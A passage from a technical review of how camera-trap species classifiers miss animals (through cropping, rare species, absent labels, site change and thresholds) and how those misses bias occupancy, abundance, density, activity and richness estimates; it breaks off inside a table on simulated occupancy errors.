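Norman (2022), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, used images from tropical forest with different levels of disturbance. With whole images, F1 was 0.47 overall and 0.27 at a disturbance level absent from the training images. Cropping the images raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.73, reducing the drop in unfamiliar habitat from 0.20 to 0.04.

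Other tests also found a benefit from cropping, but a less complete one. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), cropping improved accuracy by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three datasets, but accuracy was still around 15% lower at new locations. In the work behind SpeciesNet, Ahumada and colleagues found a 25% improvement from cropping and confirmed it on two public datasets.

Cropping removes the scenery and enlarges the animal, and either change could improve a classifier's results. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) reports how well three models detected signs of the disease in whole frames at 224 and 896 pixels and in crops of the chimpanzees. The crops gave better results than the whole frames at both resolutions, so increasing the resolution of the whole frame was not enough to match cropping. The test doesn't fully separate the two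 effects, because an animal that fills less than a quarter of the frame's width still appears larger in a crop enlarged to 224 pixels than in a whole frame at 896 pixels.

The heron study suggests that unfamiliar backgrounds explain only part of the recall lost at new sites. Burkard and colleagues trained a detector on pictures from a single camera. Its recall was 0.90 on new pictures from that camera and 0.49 at the other cameras, a drop of 41 points. Standard MegaDetector, which was not trained on pictures from any of these cameras, also lost recall, falling 22 points from 0.79 to 0.57. It could not have learned the first camera's background, so the herons at the other cameras were probably harder to see. This difference may account for about half of the trained model's loss.

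When researchers applied two video classifiers to deer and pigs on the tropical island of Guam, training on similar animals mattered more than training in similar vegetation. The classifier trained in temperate forests, on similar-looking roe deer and wild boar, was 78–84% accurate. The one trained in African tropical forest, where the vegetation is more like Guam's, was only 39–67% accurate.

Cropping also has drawbacks. A cropped picture leaves out neighbouring animals, and a classifier that treats each crop separately ignores the frames before and after it. People often use both to identify an animal, as *Paying Attention to Other Animal Detections Improves Camera Trap Classification Models* notes. A half-hidden antelope may be unidentifiable by itself but obvious as part of a herd. Cropping depends on the detector, too. In *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species*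 (2022), the software used the whole image whenever no box scored above 0.6, so the animals that were hardest to detect did not benefit from cropping.

### Too few training images

Species with few training images tend to have low recall. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) trained six models on 47,279 Canadian images of 55 species. At cameras that had supplied training images, recall was 0.971 ± 0.014 for species with more than 1,000 training images, but 0.750 ± 0.329 for species with fewer than 500. The wide spread in the second group means the models did well on some of these species but missed most images of others.

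This comparison is between different species, so the rare ones may also have been smaller or better hidden. Norman changed the training data instead. Overall accuracy rose from 72.8% to 82.8% when training images were added, and to 76.3% when the rarest species were left out. However, a model trained without those species can never identify them.

A simple calculation shows why a rare species can have reliable labels and low recall at the same time. Suppose a model has trained on 4,500 images of deer and 50 of lynx, and a new picture shows a blurred animal whose visible features are ten times as common in pictures of lynx as in pictures of deer. Since deer are 90 times as common in the training data, the odds of a lynx are

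10 × 50/4,500 = 1/9

The model gives the lynx a probability of 10% and labels the picture "deer". It labels a picture "lynx" only when the visible evidence favours a lynx by more than 90 to 1. Its lynx labels are therefore nearly always right, but it misses every lynx that is not clearly visible. It finds nearly all the deer, but some of the animals it labels "deer" are lynx that were hard to see.

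A few species usually dominate camera-trap images. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied 546 camera traps and found that the two most common species made up about 71% of the images at an average camera. The two most common species had about 4,500 images between them, and the two rarest had about 49.

One remedy is a training method called balanced softmax. If *s* is the network's score for a species and *n* its number of training images, the method calculates the probability of species *y* during training as

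*n<sub>y</sub>* exp(*s<sub>y</sub>*) / Σ *n<sub>c</sub>* exp(*s<sub>c</sub>*)

where the sum runs over all species *c*. The formula already accounts for the greater number of deer, so the network does not have to learn to favour them. When the model is in use, the software drops the counts and compares the scores alone. In the example, this leaves odds of 10 to 1 for the lynx, so the model labels the picture "lynx". But if deer really are 90 times as common at the site, nine out of ten such pictures show deer, and the extra recall for lynx comes with many false lynx records.

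### Species missing from the label list

A model has zero recall for any species that is not on its list, however clear the picture is. It may label the animal as a similar species, give it a broader label such as "mammal", or mark the image as blank. SpeciesNet's list lacked some animals found only in Australia. According to Birch and Morris, the Wildlife Observatory of Australia therefore trained a version on species such as the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl.

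Rajmohan and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of training on 15 species from the Australian Wet Tropics. On images from areas kept out of training, average F1 was 0.909 for the adapted SpeciesNet and 0.133 for the original. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the original had to choose from its full worldwide list, while the adapted model chose from only the 15 species. A fairer comparison is with a model the team trained from scratch on local images, which scored 0.839, with a spread of 0.171 between training runs. Adapting a broad model gave a better and probably more dependable result than training on local images alone.

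### Change at a fixed camera

Even a model that has learned one camera's surroundings can lose accuracy as plants grow, snow falls and different animals arrive. Jeon and colleagues divided the pictures from each of their 546 cameras into periods of at least 30 days, trained models on the earlier periods and tested them on the next one. They used BioCLIP 2, a general model that can classify more than 800,000 species, and gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. They measured the average recall across species.

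On 20 representative cameras, a model that kept learning from past pictures scored 82.2%. A model trained on pictures from all periods, including later ones, scored 90.4%. The difference of about eight points is an upper estimate of how much change over time lowered the score, because the second model also had more training images. Neither score accounts for animals that the detector missed, since the team kept only images in which MegaDetector had found an animal with a confidence above 0.8.

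At eight cameras that had run for more than a year, the team also stopped updating the model partway through and tested it on all later pictures. Average accuracy was 76.2% with no local training, fell to 73.1% when updating stopped after a quarter of the periods, and rose to 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three-quarters. These scores are not strictly comparable, because stopping later left a shorter stretch of pictures to test on.

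Changes at a site over time can raise the false-alarm rate more than the miss rate. Moallem and colleagues trained a model to find animals in daytime pictures taken at watering fountains in Texas in 2017, then tested it on pictures from the same sites in 2019. Recall fell from 87% to 81.4%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 22.3%. The model misclassified the changed background as animals, so a project that used it would mainly have noticed more empty pictures to check.

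### Names withheld at the output

The steps so far can cause both misses and false positives. In the last step, rules decide whether a score is good enough to become a species name. These rules are deliberately set to allow more misses in exchange for fewer false positives.

Suppose the classifier's best guess for a marten is "badger", with a low score. If the software reports this guess, it produces a false positive for badger and a miss for marten. If it reports only "mammal", it avoids the false positive but still misses the marten. But if the animal really was a badger, reporting only "mammal" creates a miss. A stricter rule for naming species can therefore remove false positives, but it cannot remove misses, and it adds one each time it withholds a correct name.

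By Birch and Morris's figures, SpeciesNet gives a species name to 830 out of 1,000 animals, and about 784 of those names are right and 46 wrong. It leaves the other 170 without a species name. Precision is 0.945 and recall is 0.78. Suppose it could not fall back to broader groups and had to name those 170 as well. If it got 60% of them right (an invented figure), it would add 102 correct names and 68 wrong ones, and precision and recall would both be 0.89.

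According to the documentation for Google's *SpeciesNet*, the developers designed the rules mainly to reduce the work of reviewing pictures. They considered labeling an animal as blank worse than giving it the wrong species name. A reviewer can still find the 170 animals under their broader labels, but an analysis that uses only species names misses all of them.

Geographic filters also raise precision but lower recall. A filter for England removes kangaroo labels, which would almost certainly be wrong, but it would also remove the correct label for a kangaroo that had escaped from a zoo. More seriously, a filter could hide the first records of an invasive species if the country's list excludes that species.

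Designers can also set the rules to favour false positives over missed animals. Alsini describes a bait station for invasive wild dogs and foxes that uses a threshold of only 5%, because its developers judged that the two kinds of error have different consequences. In the field, it was 90% accurate and correctly rejected 96% of other images.

### Misses that a lower threshold can recover

A lower threshold recovers an animal only if the software found it and gave the right species a usable score. SpeciesNet users can try this without running the models again, because the output file lists every box with a score above 0.01 and the classifier's five best guesses, including those that the geographic filter later rejects. The file also records which rule produced the final label. A project can search it for images labelled "mammal" that have "badger" among the guesses, and send those images to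 a person to check.

Some misses remain at any threshold, such as distant animals that the detector drew no box around, species that are not on the list, and lynx that the classifier confidently takes for deer. (SpeciesNet has a second chance with animals that have no box, because it then classifies the whole image.)

For the lake birds, lowering MegaDetector's threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 recovered about half of the bird images it had missed, but nearly all of its detections were then wrong. Recovering the other half would take a better detector or a person to review the images.

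### What local retraining recovers

Training a classifier on local pictures can recover animals that it would miss at any threshold, sometimes with little effort. For the bats, 500 local annotations raised accuracy to 95.5–99.9% at all six new sites, including those with unusual camera positions. The accuracy of an Arctic small-mammal classifier fell from 98.2% to 82.1% in two new study areas. Retraining it on 3,276 of the more than 400,000 new images raised accuracy to 94.8%.

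The Arctic project accepts labels automatically only if their score is above 0.9. Retraining also raised the share of labels above that threshold from 73.7% to 94.9%, so fewer would need a person's approval.

Retraining can raise recall without increasing false alarms. Burkard and colleagues found that training on images from all their cameras raised recall for herons from 0.62 to 0.80 and precision from 0.08 to 0.33, compared with standard MegaDetector. Some of the gain in precision is to be expected because MegaDetector detects any animal, while the retrained model detected only herons. Two out of three heron labels were still wrong after retraining. Herons appeared in only 1.5% of the test images, so false alarms outnumbered correct labels even at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

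The drawback was much greater for the Everglades snakes, where retraining MegaDetector on pictures from the study raised the already high number of false positives about tenfold.

Retraining can also lower recall. When Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 in the ordinary way on all earlier pictures from each of the 20 cameras, average recall across species fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, and it fell at every camera. Change over time was only part of the cause, because ordinary retraining did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras even when the training and test pictures came from the same periods. The model had so few images of the rarer species that it became biased towards the common ones.

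The team's better method, which produced the 82.2% above, combined balanced softmax with a technique that changes only a small part of the network, so the model keeps more of what it learned from its original training data. In a test on 20 cameras, each technique alone improved accuracy by less than 1% over ordinary retraining, but together they gave a large gain. After retraining with both techniques on pictures from all periods, the model was better than the original at 474 of the 546 cameras. A project that retrains a classifier should therefore compare the new model with the old one on later pictures, separately for each species, before switching to the new one.

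## How missed detections enter estimates of occupancy, abundance and activity

Even a retrained classifier misses some animals, and the effect on a survey's results depends on what ecologists estimate from the labels. Occupancy models account for missing records, so they can correct for a classifier's misses if recall is about the same at every site. Relative abundance indices and some density formulas do not, so their estimates fall in direct proportion to recall. Estimated activity patterns keep their shape unless recall changes over the day.

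### Occupancy with the same recall everywhere

The standard occupancy model comes from MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*. Write ψ for occupancy and p for the detection probability. Suppose a site has records of a species on the second and fourth of five occasions. The species must be present, so the probability of this history is

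ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

A site without any records has two possible explanations. Either the species was there and went unrecorded five times, or it was absent:

ψ × (1 − p)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying these probabilities over all the sites gives the likelihood, and the software searches for the values of ψ and p that maximize it. In the full model, p can differ between sites and occasions. In the paper's example, volunteers listened for American toads at 29 wetlands in Maryland and heard them at 10, or 34%. The model estimated occupancy at 49%.

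The model assumes that the species stays present or absent throughout the survey. It also assumes that there are no false positives, which are records of the species where it is absent.

A classifier adds one more step at which a record can be lost. Findlay, Briers and White, in *Component processes of detection probability in camera-trap studies*, describe detection as a chain in which an animal passes the camera, triggers the sensor, appears in the image and is clear enough to be useful, and they multiply the probabilities of these steps to get the detection probability. They filmed otters, foxes and badgers with closed-circuit television to find out what the camera traps missed. Animals that passed only a metre away often failed to trigger the camera, and over 20% of the data for every species was lost this way.

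Let ρ be the classifier's recall per occasion. This is the share of occasions with the species in the images on which at least one of those images gets the right label. The probability that the species enters the dataset on one occasion is then pρ, which replaces p throughout the likelihood. For a site without records, the probability becomes

ψ × (1 − pρ)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − ψ)

The likelihood has the same form as before, so the model estimates pρ in place of p, and nobody has to measure recall separately. Suppose occupancy is 0.6, p is 0.5 and there are five occasions. With perfect labels, the share of sites with at least one record is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>), or 0.58. With a recall of 0.5, pρ is 0.25 and the share falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>), or 0.46. In both cases, given enough sites, the model estimates occupancy at 0.6.

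Low recall makes the estimate less certain. For a survey of 100 sites, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 with perfect labels and 0.08 with a recall of 0.5. At that recall, the survey would need about 2.4 times as many sites to match the standard error with perfect labels.

Misses can also lower the detection probability enough to make occupancy estimates unreliable. MacKenzie and colleagues simulated 243 combinations of sites, occasions and probabilities. Estimates were reasonably unbiased when the detection probability was at least 0.3 with five or more occasions, or at least 0.5 with two. They advised caution about occupancy estimates close to 1 when the detection probability is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven occasions. If the detection probability is 0.3 before classification and the classifier's recall is 0.4, the effective detection probability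 is 0.12. At such low values, the simulated estimates tended to be too high when true occupancy was 0.5 or 0.7, so misses do not always make a species look scarcer.

With only one occasion, the model cannot correct for misses. The chance of a record is ψpρ, and a low value could mean a rare species, a poor camera or a poor classifier. *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025) describes this kind of problem, in which the data determine the product of occupancy and detection but not the two separately. Repeated occasions separate ψ from pρ but not p from ρ. Separating p from ρ requires a model with a separate identification step, such as the one in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models* (Monchy, 2025), and some outside knowledge of how well the classifier performs.

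### Occupancy with unequal recall

Now suppose recall is 0.9 at half the sites and 0.1 at the other half, regardless of whether the species is present. Average recall is still 0.5, but the effective detection probability is 0.45 at the first group of sites and 0.05 at the second. Of 100 sites, 60 have the species, 30 in each group. After five occasions, about 28 of the 30 high-recall sites have records of the species, but only about 7 of the 30 low-recall sites do.

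| Recall per occasion | Share of sites with a record | Estimated occupancy (true value 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at every site | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 at every site | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 at half, 0.1 at half | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The last estimate comes from a model that assumes the same detection probability at every site. Four-fifths of the sites with records are high-recall sites, where records are frequent, so the model estimates the detection probability at 0.39 when the true average is 0.25. At 0.39, the species would go undetected on all five occasions at only about 8% of occupied sites. The model therefore adds only three or four sites to the 35 with records, when it should add 25.

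Surveying more sites would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias. More occasions would reduce the bias somewhat, because each one gives another chance to detect the species at low-recall sites. With 20 occasions, the estimate rises to 0.49. But if the classifier never labels the species at some sites, those sites will look empty however long the survey lasts.

*On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (2022) shows that models underestimate occupancy if they ignore differences in detection between sites. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating abundance from repeated presence–absence data or point counts*, found the same bias in every situation they simulated where detection differed because some sites had more animals than others. Neither paper is about classifiers, but the model's likelihood is the same whether the camera or the classifier misses an animal.

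### False habitat effects

Many surveys are used to find out which habitats a species prefers, but recall may well differ between habitats. Suppose badgers occupy 60% of sites in both meadow and woodland, with p = 0.5 and five occasions, but undergrowth lowers the classifier's recall from 0.9 in meadows to 0.5 in woodland. A model that lets occupancy vary with habitat but keeps detection constant would estimate occupancy at 0.63 in meadows and 0.51 in woodland. If recall in woodland were 0.1, the estimates would be 0.62 and 0.15, and badgers would appear to avoid woodland.

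Unequal recall can also hide a real preference. If badgers occupied 50% of meadow sites and 70% of woodland sites, recalls of 0.9 and 0.5 would narrow the difference to 0.54 versus 0.60.

The usual remedy is to let detection vary with habitat as well. In the model by MacKenzie and colleagues, site characteristics can explain occupancy, detection or both. Repeated occasions within each habitat then show that occupied woodland sites produce fewer records, and the occupancy estimates return to 0.6 for both habitats. The detection part of the model can also include conditions that change between occasions, such as weather, snow and season.

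This remedy works only for causes of misses that someone has recorded. Researchers usually know which cameras stood in woodland, but they are less likely to know which ones pointed at a path eight metres away instead of three, or had a background unlike anything in the training data. The remedy also needs enough records. At a recall of 0.1, the effective detection probability in woodland is 0.05, far below the level at which MacKenzie and colleagues found reliable estimates from five occasions.

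### Sites with few animals lose the most

Even if a classifier performs equally well at every site, its recall per survey occasion can vary with the number of visits recorded. If a camera records one badger visit in a week, a single miss removes the species from that week's data, but if it records ten, the classifier would have to miss all ten to have the same effect.

Royle and Nichols describe the underlying relationship. If a site has N animals and each has a probability r of being detected on one occasion, independently of the others, the probability of recording the species is

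p = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

A classifier that misses a fixed share of the detected animals changes r to rρ, where ρ is now its recall per animal. With r = 0.3 and a recall of 0.5, the effect is:

| Animals at the site | Chance of a record, perfect labels | Chance of a record, recall 0.5 | Share of records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 17% |

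Suppose again that true occupancy is 0.6, with one animal at half of the occupied sites and ten at the rest. Over five occasions, the constant-detection model would estimate occupancy at 0.55 even with perfect labels, because detection already differs between sites. The classifier's misses lower the estimate to 0.47. A species is most likely to go entirely undetected at sites with few animals, such as those at the edge of its range or those it has just colonised.

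Royle and Nichols used this relationship to estimate abundance. They assumed that the number of animals per site follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and estimated λ and r from repeated records of presence. If a classifier has the same recall for every animal, the model estimates rρ instead of r, and the estimate of λ is unaffected. If misses were concentrated at certain sites, the model would underestimate abundance there.

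They tested the method on five bird species that one observer had counted 11 times at 50 roadside stops in New Hampshire. For all five, a model with varying abundance fitted better than the constant-detection model. It raised estimated occupancy from 0.42 to 0.49 for hermit thrushes but made almost no difference for wood thrushes. The abundance estimates depended heavily on the assumed distribution. The Poisson version gave an average of 2.2 wood thrushes per stop, while the more flexible negative binomial version gave 29.7, which the authors considered impossible. The method can therefore make up for missed detections when recall is even, but its abundance estimates are reliable only if it assumes the right distribution of animals across sites.

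### Relative abundance indices

A relative abundance index has no repeated occasions from which to estimate missed detections. If false positives are rare, the index is the true number of events per unit of camera time multiplied by event-level recall. If two badger populations each produced ten events per 100 camera-days, but recall was 0.8 at one site and 0.5 at the other, their indices would be 8 and 5, and the first population would appear to be 1.6 times as large as the second.

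When false positives are common, the exact relationship is

number of labelled events = true number of events × recall / precision

A classifier with equal precision and recall gives the right total, because it adds as many false records as it misses true ones. If precision is high and recall is low, the total is too low. This is one reason a system tuned for reliable labels can produce worse counts than one that makes more mistakes of both kinds.

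Constant recall does not distort comparisons, because it lowers every index by the same percentage. But changing the software can change recall. If a project switched between two years from the original to the retrained model in the garden test by Hitchcock and colleagues, its hedgehog index would more than double even if the number of hedgehogs stayed the same. Running the new model on the old pictures as well solves this, provided the project has kept them.

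Ecologists disagreed about such indices long before they used classifiers. MacKenzie and colleagues called it unwise to use a raw count as an index of abundance, because a change in the count may only reflect a change in detection. Other findings have supported such indices. Carbone, Christie and colleagues, in *The use of photographic rates to estimate densities of tigers*, compared 19 studies and found that the number of camera-days per tiger photograph was correlated with independent estimates of density. *Camera Trapping Photographic Rate as an Index of Density in Forest Ungulates* reports a closer match for Harvey's duiker at six sites in Tanzania, where a straight line relating photographic rate to density explained 90% of the variation.

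A line like that can convert a photographic rate into a density, but only if the rate comes from the same kind of labels as those used to fit the line. If ecologists fit the line to a classifier's labels, the slope already accounts for a constant recall, so it causes no bias. If they instead fit a line through zero to expert labels and apply it to labels from a classifier with a recall of 0.7, every density comes out 30% too low.

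### The random encounter model

The random encounter model estimates density directly for animals that nobody can tell apart. *Cameras or Camus?*, a comparison of camera traps with surveys of tracks in snow, gives the formula as

D = (y / t) × π / (v r (2 + θ))

where D is the density, y the number of independent detections, t the number of camera-days, v the distance an animal travels in a day, and r and θ the radius and angle of the zone in which the camera detects animals. The angle is in radians.

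The formula treats animals as if they were gas molecules drifting past the camera. Averaged over all directions of approach, a zone of this shape is r(2 + θ)/π wide. An animal that moves a distance v each day therefore meets the camera as often as if it swept a strip of that width, and the expected number of meetings over t days is

y = D × v × t × r(2 + θ)/π

Rearranging this gives the formula for D. The density estimate is proportional to y, and no other term adjusts for missed detections, so an event-level recall of 0.7 makes the estimate 30% too low.

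How much missed detections matter in practice depends on the other errors in the estimate. Cusack, Swanson and colleagues (2015), in *Applying a random encounter model to estimate lion density from camera traps*, tested the model in the Serengeti, where a long-running study provided an almost exact count of the female lions in each pride. In grassland in the dry season, the cameras recorded 131 events in 5,348 camera-days. Putting their measurements into the formula gives about 0.45 females per square kilometre, while the pride census gives about 0.12. Many of the cameras were on isolated trees, where lions rest in the shade, so the animals were not moving past them at random. With only the 33 night-time events, the formula gives about 0.14.

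Volunteers supplied those labels. If a classifier had missed 72% of the lions, the estimate from all events would have been almost exactly right, because two large errors would have cancelled out. With a recall of 0.7, the night-time estimate, which was good, would have been about 24% too low. Agreement with a known density is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has found most of the animals.

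The other quantities in the formula can cause errors as large as those from recall. Cusack and colleagues calculated that a 1% change in the radius changes the density estimate by 1%, the same as a 1% change in recall, while a 1% change in the angle changes it by 0.3%. In *Most Random-Encounter-Model Density Estimates in Camera-Based Predator–Prey Studies Are Unreliable*, Murphy, Nolan and colleagues (2024) found that placing cameras to target a predator inflated the density estimates for both the predator and its prey. Borrowing travel distances from other studies, species or periods also changed the results substantially.

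Ecologists can correct for some misses by estimating the detection radius from the distances of animals that the classifier has labelled. If the classifier misses distant animals, the estimated radius is smaller, which raises the density estimate and offsets some of the effect of those misses. This does not correct for misses of nearby animals. Cusack and colleagues instead measured the radius by crawling towards a test camera and noting where it first triggered. This gives the range of the sensor, which is the same however many animals the classifier misses, so it does not correct for them.

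### Abundance methods that estimate detection

Capture–recapture works for species such as tigers, whose stripes identify each individual. Suppose an area has 50 tigers, and two surveys each photograph 20 of them, with 8 in both. The simplest population estimate is 20 × 20 / 8, or 50. If a classifier misses half of the tigers in each survey at random, each survey records 10 tigers, with 2 in both, and the estimate is 10 × 10 / 2, which is still 50.

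As with occupancy, the correction fails when recall is unequal. Suppose recall is 0.9 for half of the tigers and 0.1 for the rest, perhaps because some live in thicker forest. Each survey still detects 10 animals on average, but an average of 3.28 now appear in both surveys, because both tend to detect the same easily found tigers. The estimate falls to about 30. Unequal detection also affects estimates of survival. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models* (2020) simulated 1,600 animals in two groups with different detection probabilities. A model that assumed equal detection consistently underestimated survival, and the error grew with the difference between the groups.

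Spatial capture–recapture models also use the positions of the cameras. In *A spatially explicit capture recapture model for partially identified individuals*, Dey, Delampady and colleagues (2017) used stations with two cameras to distinguish whether a tiger passed from whether a camera recorded it. If only one camera photographs a tiger, the other must have missed it. Using data from Nagarahole in India, they estimated that a camera recorded a passing tiger with a probability of 0.489. If the cameras fail independently, both record the tiger on about 24% of passes, exactly one does on 50%, and neither does on 26%.

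The same two-camera design could in principle include a classifier's misses, but those are less likely to be independent between cameras. Both cameras photograph the same animal in the same light, and the same software labels both sets of pictures. If the software tends to miss the tiger in both sets, few cases will have a record from only one camera, and the estimated number of misses will be too low.

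N-mixture models use repeated counts of animals that nobody can tell apart. In the version described in *spAbundance* (2023), the count at a site on each visit follows a binomial distribution:

count ~ Binomial(N, p)

where N is the number of animals at the site and p the probability of counting each one. If a classifier finds each counted animal with probability ρ, independently of the others, the count follows Binomial(N, pρ). The model then estimates pρ as the detection probability, and the estimate of N needs no further correction. Only the scatter of repeated counts, together with the differences between sites, separates a small population that is easy to detect from a large one that is hard to detect. Anything else that makes the counts vary, such as a week of fog in which the classifier finds almost nothing, can distort this separation. Camera traps also stretch the model's assumptions,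 because one badger may walk past five times and add five to the count.

Estimates also depend on what a model assumes about detection. *Assessing the impacts of time to detection distribution assumptions on detection probability* (2016) reports that wrongly assuming a constant detection rate can bias estimates from N-mixture models of bird counts. For ovenbirds in a Minnesota forest, more flexible assumptions gave lower estimates of detection probability and therefore higher estimates of abundance.

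Distance sampling corrects for animals that are missed because they are far away. Howe, Buckland and colleagues (2017), in *Distance sampling with camera traps*, adapted it to cameras by recording each animal's distance at fixed moments, such as every two seconds. Their estimate of density is

D = 2t Σ n<sub>k</sub> / (θ w² Σ T<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>)

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of observations at camera k, T<sub>k</sub> the time it ran, t the interval between moments, θ the camera's angle of view and w the greatest distance included. The software estimates P<sub>k</sub>, the probability of recording an animal within that distance, from how quickly observations decline with distance from the camera.

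If recall falls with distance, observations become scarcer faster with distance, so P<sub>k</sub> gets smaller and the density estimate goes back up. But the method assumes that detection is certain right in front of the camera. If the classifier misses 10% of animals even there, the estimate is 10% too low, regardless of recall farther away. Howe and colleagues note a similar problem when an animal is so close that only part of it is visible and nobody can identify the species. They had too few very close observations, so they left out those under two metres. Doing the same with a classifier would remove the bias only if it found every animal just beyond that distance.

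Distance sampling also depends on recall for each image, whereas the random encounter model counts each visit once. Howe and colleagues obtained 11,324 distances from 806 videos of Maxwell's duikers, or about 14 per video. If a classifier labels every image separately, each missed image removes an observation, even if the rest of the visit is labelled correctly. Giving all the images in a visit the same label would recover most of these observations.

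### Activity patterns

If f(h) is the true share of a species' events in hour h and ρ(h) the recall in that hour, the recorded share is

f(h) × ρ(h) / Σ f(h) ρ(h)

where the sum runs over all 24 hours. If recall is the same in every hour, it cancels out. A classifier that misses 90% of the animals evenly gives a curve with the right shape, though one based on far fewer records.

Suppose instead that recall is 0.5 at night and 0.9 by day, and that 60% of a species' events occur at night. Out of 100 events, the classifier detects 30 of the 60 at night and 36 of the 40 by day. Only 30 of the 66 detected events, or 45%, are at night, so a mainly nocturnal animal appears slightly more active by day.

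Camera settings can cause this kind of difference even if recall per image is constant. For the Serengeti cameras that took three pictures per trigger by day and one at night, a recall of 0.5 per image would give an event-level recall of 0.875 by day and 0.5 at night if misses were independent. Cusack and colleagues considered the number of pictures unimportant for their lions, because a lion was visible in the first picture in 98.6% of daytime events. That is good evidence for labels made by people, but weaker evidence for a classifier, which may need the second or third picture to get a clear view.

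Ecologists also use time stamps to study interactions between species, as Sollmann (2018) describes in *A gentle introduction to camera trap data analysis*. Suppose a predator and its smaller prey both have 60% of their events at night. If the classifier's recall for the predator is the same at all hours, but its recall for the prey is 0.5 at night and 0.9 by day, the predator appears to be 60% nocturnal and the prey 45%. The prey then seems to avoid the predator's active hours, although the two species are equally nocturnal.

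Errors in the activity pattern can also bias density estimates. Animals asleep in a burrow cannot pass a camera, so some methods divide the density estimate by the activity level, the proportion of the day that animals are active. One way to estimate this level is to assume that all animals are active at the peak of the activity curve and divide the curve's average height by its peak height. If the 60% of events at night and 40% by day are spread evenly over 12 hours each, the true activity level is 0.83, but the recorded pattern gives 0.92. Overall recall in this example is 0.66, which alone would make the density estimate 34% too low. Dividing by the inflated activity level makes it 40% too low.

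### Species richness

For species richness, it does not matter how many records of a species the classifier misses, as long as it finds one. If a species has n events at a site and the classifier misses each independently with probability 1 − ρ, the chance of losing the species altogether is

(1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup>

With a recall of 0.6, the chance of missing a species entirely is 40% if it has one event, 16% if it has two and 1% if it has five. A site with 12 common species and 8 that passed the camera only once would appear to have about 17 species instead of 20, and the missing species would all be rare.

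Even large surveys include species that are rarely recorded. Kays, Tilak and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring wild animal communities with arrays of motion sensitive camera traps*, recorded 17,111 animal detections of 25 species in a year on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The number of mammal species levelled off after 15 to 25 camera placements of eight days each. But four of the 19 larger mammals that could occur there are very rarely recorded on the island, including the jaguar. A classifier could miss thousands of agoutis, which are among the island's most frequently recorded animals, without changing the species count, but missing one picture of a jaguar could remove that species from the count. More camera time gives the classifier more chances to detect a rare species, unless its labels don't include that species.

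## Simulations that add classification errors to survey data

In a simulated survey, researchers know where every animal is, so they can add classification errors to the records and measure how far the estimates move from the true values. *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference* (2021) called for a study of this kind, and at least three teams have since published one. In the study on occupancy, false positives distorted the estimates far more than missed animals did. There is less evidence on density and activity, but low recall seems more harmful to those estimates.

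### Errors added to an occupancy survey

For *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, Santoro and colleagues (2025) simulated a landscape of 10,000 cells in which both occupancy and detection varied from place to place. They made nine versions, combining a true occupancy of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 chance of detecting the species at least once in five occasions. (Per occasion, those chances are about 0.04, 0.13 and 0.28.) For each version they then went through the following steps:

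1. They sampled 200 cells as camera sites, drew at random which ones had the species, and generated five occasions of detections and non-detections.
2. They flipped some detections to non-detections to reach a chosen recall, and some non-detections to detections to reach a chosen precision. Each measure ran from 0.50 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, which makes 2,601 pairs.
3. They fitted a standard occupancy model and predicted occupancy in all 10,000 cells.
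4. They repeated this 100 times, averaged the predictions, and calculated the root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between predicted and true occupancy.

Santoro and colleagues then used a regression to relate this error to the four quantities they had varied. They report that raising precision by one standard deviation lowered the error by 0.621 standard deviations. The figure was 0.129 for true occupancy, 0.027 for recall and 0.013 for detection probability.

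The unit for the error looks wrong, because the team standardised the four predictors but not the error. The regression also has a log link, so each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the error. Raising precision by one standard deviation, about 15 percentage points here, multiplies the error by e<sup>−0.621</sup>, or 0.54, a reduction of 46%. The same increase in recall reduces the error by about 3%. With the other predictors at their averages, raising precision from 0.50 to 1.00 reduces the error by about 88%, while raising recall over the same range reduces it by about 9%.

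Some of this contrast comes from how the team measured error. Low recall mainly makes estimates scatter more widely around the right value, and averaging 100 surveys before comparing them with the truth removes most of that scatter. An ecologist has only one survey, so the 3% understates the error that low recall causes in practice. The simulation also covers recall only down to 0.50, while the garden hedgehog model had a recall of 0.20 before retraining.

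### Why false positives do more damage

A smaller calculation shows where the difference comes from. Take 200 sites, 40 of them occupied, with five occasions and a detection probability of 0.275. With perfect labels, the survey has about 55 records. The last column gives the occupancy that a model with constant detection would estimate on average:

| Recall | Precision | True records | False records | Estimated occupancy (true value 0.20) |
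|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 55 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 28 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 55 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28 | 28 | 0.54 |

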